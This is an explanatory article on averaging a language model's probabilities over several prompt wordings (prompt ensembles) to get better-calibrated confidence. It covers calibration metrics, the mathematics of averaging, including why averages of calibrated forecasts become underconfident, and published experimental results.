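# Averaging over prompts to get calibrated confidence from language models

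## What a prompt ensemble is and what calibrated confidence means

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. When the text is a question, these probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence in an answer, but they depend on the question's wording and layout as well as its content. A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts that present the same question in different ways. The user gives them all to the same model and combines the outputs, most simply by averaging the probabilities. The average is meant to depend less on phrasing and to come closer to how often the model is right.

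Suppose a user asks a language model which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide as the options, and tries the question in three forms. The first uses a new prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout around a question, and the model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.90. The second paraphrases the question ("What is the air around us mostly made of?"), and nitrogen gets 0.75. The third keeps the original wording but lists the options in a different order, and nitrogen gets 0.45, still the highest of the four.

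Those numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had BERT, an early Google language model, fill in the maker of DirectX, a Microsoft product. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 0.35 and Microsoft 0.11. With a blank before "released the DirectX", Microsoft came first at 0.17. After "DirectX is created by", the two were almost level, at 0.11 and 0.10. None of Microsoft's three probabilities is obviously the model's real confidence in that answer.

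### Reading a confidence off a model

The most direct method looks at the probability of the answer itself. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they compute a score for every token in their vocabulary. If the prompt requires the reply to begin with a label such as A or B, one can keep the scores of the allowed labels, drop all the others and rescale:

$$p(y \mid x, t) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

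Here x is the question, t is the template, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of allowed labels and $z_y$ is the score of label y. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) use this method in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* with models that read images and label each input U for unsafe or S for safe. The rescaling can hide how much probability a model puts on tokens that are not labels. A model that gives U 0.30 and S 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over such tokens, comes out as 75% confident in U. For answers longer than one token, the natural measure is the product of the token probabilities. Long answers score low on this measure because of their length alone, so researchers often correct for length, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

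One can also ask the model for a percentage, which is useful because many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried asking for a guess and a probability in one reply, for the probability in a second turn, or for a phrase such as "highly likely", which they converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. On trivia questions, the percentages from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closer to the models' actual accuracy than the frequencies of their sampled answers were. Both models are now several generations old, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for newer models.

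The remaining option is to use sampled frequencies. The user asks the same question many times, with the model's temperature (its randomness setting) above zero, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. If eight runs out of ten answer nitrogen, the confidence is 0.8. The measure is coarse, since ten runs can only yield multiples of 0.1. It also takes a lot of compute for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with stated confidence. It averages the stated percentages from the runs that reached the majority answer, then takes the midpoint between that average and the share of runs that agree. For reasoning models, the probability of the final answer letter is probably the least informative measure, because the working has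 usually determined the answer by then.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy when its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. A finding about averaging one kind of confidence reading therefore may not hold for another.

### Calibration and the scores around it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally,

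$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, Y the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Calibration belongs to a body of answers. A single answer at 0.8 is right or wrong, and nobody can tell from it alone whether the 0.8 was justified.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

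$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

ECE depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, and also on which probability is binned. Guo and colleagues bin the confidence in the answer the model chose, while Weng and colleagues bin the probability of "unsafe" regardless of the decision, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

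Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, because they are computed for each answer separately. Log loss, often called negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Giving the true probabilities achieves the best expected value of either score. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a model puts 0.99 on a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, its Brier score is 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and its log loss is 4.6. The log loss would grow without limit as the 0.99 approached 1.

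AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026):

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^+ = C^-)$$

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

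This example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 14 right, with nine correct out of ten easy questions and five out of ten hard ones. Each row below shows a different way of assigning confidence to the same 20 answers. Log loss and the Brier score are computed for the event that the answer is correct.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
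|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.693 | 0.74 |

The top row gives every answer the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. This is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which six answers to distrust. Similarly, *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that a system that always forecasts the climatological probability has no ability to discriminate. It would forecast the same chance of rain every day and, over the years, be right about the frequency.

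A constant prediction can have a lower ECE than a prompt ensemble. Weng and colleagues compared their 15-prompt average with a constant prediction of 0.403, the share of unsafe items in their training data. The share in the test set from the same benchmark was 0.381, so the constant had an ECE of about 0.02, while the prompt average had 0.109. Judged by ECE alone, the constant is better, although its AUROC is 0.5 and the prompt average's is 0.731. A low ECE therefore means little unless one also checks AUROC and either log loss or the Brier score.

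The bottom row of the table has the opposite fault. It ranks the answers as well as the middle row does, but its confidences are too high, and it does worse than the constant on both the Brier score and log loss. Recalibration can often fix such overconfidence by using examples with known answers to fit a correction to the raw confidences. Poor ranking is harder to fix. The 2026 paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* includes a simulation in which confidence is well calibrated but AUROC is only 0.71, which is typical for factual questions. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate there from 25% to 5% also withholds 52% of the correct ones.

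The literature does not consistently separate calibration from ranking. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, conclude that sampling across paraphrases improves calibration, but they base this on AUROC, which measures ranking. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also uses AUROC as its main score for confidence and describes a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration, though it also plots accuracy at each confidence level. Tian and colleagues' calibration measures include both ECE and an area under a curve that depends only on how well confidence orders the answers. Such ranking results may be sound, but they don't show whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

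### What varies from prompt to prompt

A new template changes the text around the question. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), one template for multiple-choice problems asks for only the letter of the correct option, another puts the instruction before the question, and a third drops the instruction and ends with "The answer is:". A fourth adds three solved examples, and a fifth tells the model to think step by step. The last two arguably do more than reword the task, since they give the model extra information or let it work through the problem before answering.

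A paraphrase changes the wording of a question or instruction and is meant to keep its meaning. For example, Cox and colleagues reword a question about who was British prime minister after Arthur Balfour to ask who succeeded him. Jiang and colleagues generated paraphrases automatically by translating prompts into German and back. More recent work tends to use a language model to write them. Whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is a matter of judgement, and a careless one changes the question.

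An option permutation reorders the answers of a multiple-choice question without changing the wording. Four options have 24 possible orders. Using only the four cyclic orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) takes less compute and puts each option in each position once.

Resampling also produces many answers to combine, but it keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the random draw. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which popularised resampling, describes the method as a "self-ensemble" on top of a single model. If the model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.90 under one prompt, about 900 of a thousand samples will be nitrogen, and more sampling won't reveal that reordering the list would have given 0.45. Cox and colleagues separate the two operations by comparing six samples from the original question with one sample from each of six paraphrases, which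 keeps the number of samples equal. *Compared to What?* (2026) also measures the variation from resampling an unchanged prompt separately from the variation caused by paraphrasing.

Averaging over different models is an older method. Separately trained networks have different weights and make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel in the average. A prompt ensemble uses only one set of weights, so averaging does not reduce an error that the model makes under every wording.

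### The averaging procedure

With K prompts, the basic method runs as follows.

1. Write K prompts that put the same question, and settle on them before seeing any results.
2. Run the model on each prompt and read off a probability for every allowed answer.
3. Line the answers up by content. If nitrogen is option B in one order and option D in another, its probability under B belongs with its probability under D.
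4. For each answer y, take the mean probability:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, t_k)$$

5. Choose the answer with the highest mean, and use that mean as the confidence.

In the formula, $t_k$ stands for everything that distinguishes the k-th prompt, whether that is its template, its paraphrase or the order of its options. For the atmosphere question, the mean is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.70.

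Nearly every step has variants. One can count votes instead of averaging probabilities, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) compares the two methods over five templates. Voting ignores how probable the answer was under each prompt. Nitrogen came first under all three prompts, so its share of the vote is 100%, although its mean probability is 0.70. One can also take the answer from a single prompt and use the others only to estimate confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this for models that control robots. The original instruction determines what the robot does, and 20 rephrasings each contribute a confidence estimate to the average.

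A prompt ensemble can average either probabilities or their logarithms, and "averaging prompts" can refer to either method in papers. Jiang and colleagues average the logarithms and then rescale, which penalises any answer that even one prompt makes very unlikely. If two prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 on a yes-or-no question, the plain mean is 0.455 and the logarithmic version is about 0.23.

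### Where the idea came from

Prompt ensembles began as a way to get more correct answers. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how many facts BERT held, and reasoned that a fact missed with one wording might be retrieved with another. The hand-written prompts of an existing benchmark retrieved 31.1% of the facts. Using the best single prompt they found for each type of fact raised that to 34.1%, and combining prompts raised it to 39.6%.

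By 2021 prompt ensembling was common enough that Liu, Jiang and colleagues gave it its own section in their survey, *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*. They trace it to the much older machine learning practice of combining several systems, and describe plain averaging, weighted averaging and majority voting. Their reasons for using several prompts are that different prompts have complementary strengths, that the user no longer has to find the single best one, and that performance becomes more stable. Calibration was not among these reasons, but two years later a different group, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, made it the main purpose in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*. Ensembles of separately trained networks were already known to improve calibration, but training and running several large language models is expensive. Varying the prompt made it possible to build an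 ensemble from a single model.

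## What the mathematics of averaging guarantees

Averaging the probabilities from several prompts never gives a worse log loss or Brier score than those prompts get on average. This holds for any model and any question because both scores are convex. There is no such guarantee for calibration. Averaging usually helps if the separate prompts are overconfident, but if they are already calibrated and sometimes disagree, their mean is underconfident.

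### Log loss and the Brier score

The result for log loss is a case of Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, and for such a function the value at an average is never higher than the average of the values. Minus the logarithm is convex. So if K prompts give the true answer the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(-\log p_k\bigr)$$

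The left side is the log loss of the mean probability. The right side is the average log loss of the prompts, which is also the expected log loss of picking one of them at random. The two sides are equal only if every prompt gives the true answer the same probability.

For the Brier score one can say exactly how large the gain is. Take a yes-or-no event with outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and write $\bar{p}$ for the mean probability. Then

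$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

This follows from writing each $p_k - y$ as $(p_k - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - y)$, squaring it, and averaging over prompts. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average of $(p_k - \bar{p})^2$ is the variance across prompts, so the squared error of the mean is lower than the average squared error of the individual prompts by exactly that variance.

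Suppose three prompts give an event the probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and the event is true:

| | Probability | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| Prompt B | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.0100 |
| Prompt C | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.3600 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.358 | 0.1242 |
| Score of the mean probability | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.0625 |

The Brier scores in the last two rows differ by 0.0617, the variance of the three probabilities. If the event had been false, both scores would have been much worse (0.6242 and 0.5625), but they would still have differed by 0.0617. With more than two answer options, the identity holds for each option separately, and the total gain is the sum of the gains across options.

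The identity also determines how fast the gain grows with the number of prompts. If a user draws K prompts at random from a large pool, and the probabilities across that pool have variance σ² for a given question, averaging lowers the expected Brier score by σ²(1 − 1/K) compared with a single random prompt. Two prompts achieve half of the possible gain, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves more generally that, for any convex loss, the expected loss never rises as members join the ensemble, provided the members are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. A user who starts with the best prompt and adds worse ones breaks that condition.

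### Where the guarantee stops

These results compare the mean with the average prompt, but a user may have a prompt much better than average. In the table, two of the three prompts beat the mean. A single prompt can also beat the mean over a whole dataset. If one prompt gave every true answer a probability of 0.90 and two others gave 0.50, the mean would be 0.63, with a log loss of 0.457, compared with 0.105 for the best prompt alone.

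The mean can also beat every individual prompt if different prompts do well on different questions. Suppose one prompt assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct answers to two questions, and another assigns 0.3 and 0.9. Each prompt has an average log loss of 0.655. The mean probability is 0.6 on both questions, for a log loss of 0.511. A user needs labelled examples to find out which of these situations a particular set of prompts is in.

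Accuracy isn't a convex loss, and averaging can lower it. Suppose three prompts give the true answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on a question with two options. Two of the three prompts lead to the right answer, but the mean probability is 0.40, so the ensemble gets the question wrong. The ensemble still has a better log loss (0.92) than the prompts do on average (1.17).

*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* shows that adding independently drawn members (here, prompts) to an ensemble eventually reduces the classification error on a question if the limiting mean favours the correct answer, and increases it if the limiting mean favours a wrong one. For example, suppose each prompt puts all its probability on one of two answers and independently has a 60% chance of picking the right one. The mean of 15 such prompts favours the right answer 79% of the time. If each prompt has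 only a 40% chance of being right, the mean of 15 favours the right answer 21% of the time. Averaging makes the model's typical answer more consistent, which lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong.

ECE falls outside the guarantee for a different reason. ECE depends on which answers share a bin, and averaging changes both the confidences and the bins they land in, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply.

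### Averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Averaging can make ECE worse. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1.

For example, suppose an event has even odds of happening, and two calibrated forecasters study different evidence about it. Each gives a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. Their forecasts are independent given the truth, meaning that someone who already knew whether the event happened could not use one forecast to help predict the other. If both say 0.8, each forecast multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the correct probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. The mean is still 0.8, because averaging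 does not account for the second forecaster's new evidence.

The two forecasters agree 68% of the time. When they disagree, the mean and the correct value are both 0.5. The scores over many such events are as follows.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Mean of the two | 0.096 | 0.131 | 0.429 |
| Correct combination | 0 | 0.118 | 0.374 |

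Averaging improved the Brier score and log loss, as the mathematics guarantees, but made the calibration worse. The mean separates likely events from unlikely ones better than either forecaster does. However, its probabilities are less extreme than the frequencies at which those events actually occur.

For yes-or-no events, a few lines of algebra show why this always happens. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a quantity that they call the deviation from calibration:

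$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1 - p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the Brier score. The second is the Brier score that one would expect if the probabilities were correct. For a calibrated forecast the two terms are equal and DC is zero. DC is positive if the errors are larger than the forecast implies, which is overconfidence, and negative if they are smaller. Putting the mean into this formula gives

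$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{DC}(p_k) - 2V$$

where V is the average, over questions, of the variance across members. If every member is calibrated, the sum is zero and the mean has a DC of −2V. It can only be calibrated if V is zero, that is, if the members never disagree. For the two forecasters above, V is 0.029 and DC is −0.058.

The same equation shows when averaging helps. If the members are overconfident by an average amount D, their mean has a DC of D − 2V, where V measures how much they disagree. This is closer to zero than the members' average DC as long as V is smaller than D, but the mean becomes underconfident once V is larger than D/2. DC is only an overall figure, so it can be zero when overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others.

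Research on human experts had reached much the same conclusion for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperatures. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that a linear combination of well-calibrated experts can only reduce calibration, while an equal-weight average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than any of them alone. In his data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly up to five or six experts and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, treated the discrete and continuous cases in one framework. They argue that averaging succeeds because it tends to spread distributions out, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, the average becomes more underconfident as the crowd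 becomes more diverse.

All of this holds whether or not the forecasters are people. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* treats forecasters as human experts but states that its arguments apply equally to statistical models.

### The same effect in neural networks

Ensembles of separately trained neural networks have a reputation for improving calibration. An argument in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) suggests that they should also overshoot and become underconfident. Each network gives its own chosen answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's choice, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble of calibrated members must therefore be underconfident if it is more accurate than its average member,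 which is the usual reason for building one.

Rahaman and Thiery tested this with networks that sort photographs into the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a standard dataset. They averaged the networks' predictions once as trained and once after temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples.

| Networks | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
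| Their mean | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Their mean | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Mean of the unscaled networks, then temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The networks as trained were overconfident, and averaging cut their ECE by 40%. The scaled networks were close to calibrated, and averaging raised their ECE more than sixfold while still lowering their log loss. The argument about confidence explains a good part of this, because accuracy rose by 7.6 points while average confidence could not rise.

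In a smaller test by Rahaman and Thiery, with only 1,000 training images, increasing the ensemble from one network to 15 raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.139 but lowered the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432. The Brier score was 0.440 with four networks and 0.435 with eight. The formula σ²(1 − 1/K) for the fall in Brier score with K networks, fitted to the two endpoints, predicts scores of 0.438 and 0.434, so it describes the gain quite well.

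Wu and Gales likewise found that calibrating the members on CIFAR-100 left the ensemble underconfident. But not every unscaled ensemble needed correction. Recalibration left the ensemble's ECE at 0.016 for one type of network and lowered it from 0.116 to 0.022 for another. How much correction an average needs depends on how overconfident its members are and how much they disagree.

The practical lesson in both papers is to calibrate the ensemble's output instead of relying on calibrated members. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and fitting one temperature to the mean. When they instead fitted a single temperature to all the members to get the best average, the members were left slightly overconfident. Scaling the mean never changes which answer the ensemble chooses, but scaling before averaging can, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out.

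Predictions from one language model under different prompts probably differ less from each other than those of separately trained networks do. If so, V is smaller, and both the improvement and the overshoot should be smaller. A user can measure V without labels, but measuring the overconfidence D requires them, so a user without labels can't tell whether averaging has overshot.

### Errors that all prompts share

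The two forecasters in the example had separate evidence, but the prompts in an ensemble share one model. Two prompts that always produce the same number provide no more information than one, so if both give 0.8, the correct combined value is 0.8, not 0.94. Real prompts presumably fall between having separate evidence and always producing the same number.

A standard formula describes how much this matters. Suppose each prompt's error has variance s² across questions, and the errors of any two prompts have correlation r. The variance of a mean of K errors is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

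$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\bigl(K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2\bigr) = s^2\Bigl(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\Bigr)$$

As K grows, the second part shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. The table shows how much of a single prompt's error variance remains after averaging.

| Correlation of errors | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
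| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90.5% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of prompts does no better than averaging two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, nearly all of the error remains, and most of the small improvement comes from the first few prompts. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If all the prompts overestimate the probability by the same amount, so does their mean, for any K.

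Ariely and colleagues studied a close human analogue in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (2000). They model each estimate as an underlying confidence plus random error and consider two idealised cases. In the first, the judges' underlying confidences are independent given the truth. As the number of judges grows, the average then distinguishes true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but it also becomes increasingly underconfident. In the second, all estimates share one underlying confidence and differ only by noise. Averaging then removes the noise and converges on a fixed value, which is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

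Their experiment asked 64 volunteers to judge which of two US cities had the larger population, and asked each question several times. Averaging two estimates from the same person gave a Brier score of 0.250 and hardly changed the calibration curve. Averaging one estimate from each of two people gave 0.234. A person's second estimate evidently reflects most of the same misconceptions as the first. These volunteers were overconfident, and averaging over all 64 brought their estimates close to calibrated. Ariely and colleagues also reanalysed answers from 60 Swedish students who had not been as markedly overconfident, and averaging made their estimates underconfident. When the students' average estimate was above 0.5, the statement was true about 95% of the time.

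Rewording a question for one language model seems closer to asking one person twice than to asking two people. The comparison is loose, because a change of wording can shift answers systematically, while random noise in a person's judgement does not. Still, it suggests that averaging over 20 prompts will help less than averaging over 20 separately trained models.

### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

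One can also average on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the result back into a probability. With two answer options this is the same as the logarithmic averaging that Jiang and colleagues used. Log loss is convex on this scale too, so the log-odds average also never does worse than the average log loss of its members. Here are the results for the three prompts at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40:

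| Combination | Probability | Log loss if true | Log loss if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompts' own losses | | 0.358 | 1.936 |
| Mean probability | 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.83 | 0.188 | 1.766 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.99 | 0.009 | 4.745 |

On the log score, the log-odds mean gains 0.170 over the average prompt whether the event is true or false, just as the plain mean gains a fixed amount on the Brier score. The log-odds mean has no such guarantee on the Brier score, because one extreme prompt can pull it far from the others. If three prompts assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 to a true event, the log-odds mean is 0.17 and its Brier score is 0.69, about twice the prompts' average score of 0.34. The plain mean of the three probabilities is 0.60.

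The better average depends on why the prompts disagree. Suppose the model has an underlying confidence of 0.90 and each wording shifts its log-odds up or down by 1.5. Two opposite shifts give 0.976 and 0.668. Averaging their log-odds recovers the 0.90, while their plain mean is 0.82. If instead one prompt has produced a misleading confidence and nobody knows which, the plain mean is the natural choice, since it weights each confidence by its chance of being the right one. If the underlying 0.90 is itself overconfident, the plain mean may be closer to the truth, but only because its pull towards the middle happens to offset the overconfidence.

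Neither average solves the problem of the two forecasters who both say 0.8, because any average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. Adding the log-odds gives 0.94, but this is correct only if the evidence is independent and the prior odds are even. If the prompts share their errors, adding the log-odds can lead to the result in the last row of the table, a confidence of 0.99 and a very large loss if the event is false. A compromise is to multiply the mean log-odds by a factor estimated from labelled data, which ranges from 1 for prompts that add nothing to each other to K for fully independent ones. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a related correction that passes the plain average through a fitted curve. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, plain and log-odds means led to the same pattern of results, so the choice between them may matter less than the theory suggests when few estimates are extreme.

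### Prompts as samples from a posterior

So far every prompt has had equal weight. Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, offer a reason to weight them, together with a Bayesian account of what the average means. They treat the instruction as an unknown quantity. Before seeing any data, a prior distribution covers all the instructions that express the task, and the user's N prompts are samples from it. A set D of M labelled examples then turns the prior into a posterior, and the prediction is an average over that posterior:

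$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, p(y \mid x, t_i)$$

To find the weights, Tonolini and colleagues maximise the sum of two terms. One is the weighted log-likelihood of the labelled answers, which favours prompts that predicted them well. The other is the entropy of the weights, which favours spreading them evenly. The maximum has a simple form that matches Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the N prompts:

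$$w_i \propto \prod_{j=1}^{M} p(y_j \mid x_j, t_i)$$

With no labelled examples the weights are equal, so the plain mean is the special case in which the user has no evidence about which prompt is better. As the number of examples grows, nearly all the weight moves to one prompt. If two prompts have log losses of 0.50 and 0.55 per example, the better one has 62% of the weight after ten examples, 92% after 50, and more than 99.99% after 200.

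This collapse happens because the Bayesian model assumes that a single prompt is the right one and uses the data to find it. Two prompts that do well on different questions may have a mean that beats both, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, but if one of them is even slightly better overall, enough data will still push the other's weight to zero. The posterior is also narrower in scope than the one behind ensembles of separately trained networks, because only the prompt varies. Averaging those networks, as Rahaman and Thiery explain, roughly approximates an integral over the network weights that the training data support.

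The whole account depends on the prompts being semantically equivalent. Tonolini and colleagues call prompts equivalent if an ideal model, one trained on so much data that it has no avoidable error, would give the same probabilities under all of them. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this for real prompts, because nobody has the ideal model. It is also easy to use prompts that aren't equivalent by accident. "Is this message spam?" and "Is this message unwanted advertising?" look interchangeable, but for a fraudulent request for a password, the answer should be yes to the first question and no to the second.

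If the assumption holds, disagreement between prompts reveals something about error. Two prompts that deserve the same answer but get different ones can't both be right. Tonolini and colleagues turn this into an inequality using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a fixed model, write $p_a$ for its output under prompt a, $\bar{p}$ for the weighted mean and $p^*$ for the ideal model's output. Then

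$$\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p^*)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, \bar{p})\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, p^*)$$

The left side is the average avoidable error of the separate prompts. The first term on the right is their disagreement, which anyone can compute without labels. The second term can't be negative, so the disagreement is a lower bound on that average error. For the prompts at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, with equal weights, the bound is 0.163.

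The bound sets no upper limit on the error. The last term is the error of the mean, which can be large even when every prompt yields the same confidence. If a model assigns 0.95 confidence to the same wrong answer under every wording, the disagreement and the lower bound are both zero.

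## Experiments that average over templates and paraphrases without labelled data

Most published experiments find that averaging over templates or paraphrases, which requires no labelled examples, lowers calibration error. The reduction has reached about 40% in some overconfident models but was close to zero in other models. Whether averaging beats a well-chosen single prompt is much less clear, because most of these experiments compare it with one default wording.

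### What the average competes with

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the mean probability will do at least as well on log loss or the Brier score as the individual prompts do on average, so an experiment that finds this only confirms the inequality. A win over the original wording of a question is more informative, but the original may be worse than the rewordings, in which case any one of them would have helped too. The hardest baseline to beat is the best single prompt, and finding that prompt requires labelled data.

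Averaging over prompts also means running the model more often, which can improve calibration even when the prompt stays the same. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) used a model to label pairs of utterances from dialogues, with a prompt optimised for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Running the same prompt up to 30 times on each pair and averaging the results reduced ECE from 0.22 to 0.17.

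Cox and colleagues controlled for the effect of resampling by taking six samples per question both with and without paraphrasing. On 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, paraphrasing made the model's uncertainty better at separating right answers from wrong ones, without reducing accuracy. This result is about ranking rather than calibration, but it suggests that rewording a prompt helps in a way that rerunning it does not. Studies that read token probabilities directly have less need for this control, because an unchanged prompt gives nearly the same probabilities every time.

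### Early results with instruction-tuned models

Jiang and colleagues developed Calibration via Augmented Prompt Ensembles (CAPE) in 2023 for models trained to follow instructions, which are often overconfident. CAPE varies the prompt, for example by paraphrasing the template or reordering the answer options, and a user can run all the versions in one batch. Jiang and colleagues reported that it significantly improved calibration. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, also found better calibration when they automatically generated variations of prompts that test factual knowledge and combined the results.

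*Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, a small study by Hua, Svegliato and colleagues, shows how much averaging contributed by itself. They tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 900 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of nine datasets. The model wrote its own rewordings of each question, and Hua and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried temperature scaling with and without averaging.

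| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.141 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Average over rewordings | 0.116 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.090 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Averaging and temperature scaling | 0.039 | 0.21 | 62% |

Averaging alone reduced ECE by 18%. Temperature scaling alone, which needs labelled examples, did better on all three measures. Combining the two gave by far the lowest ECE but almost the same Brier score as scaling alone. The model was evidently still overconfident after averaging, since scaling the average helped so much.

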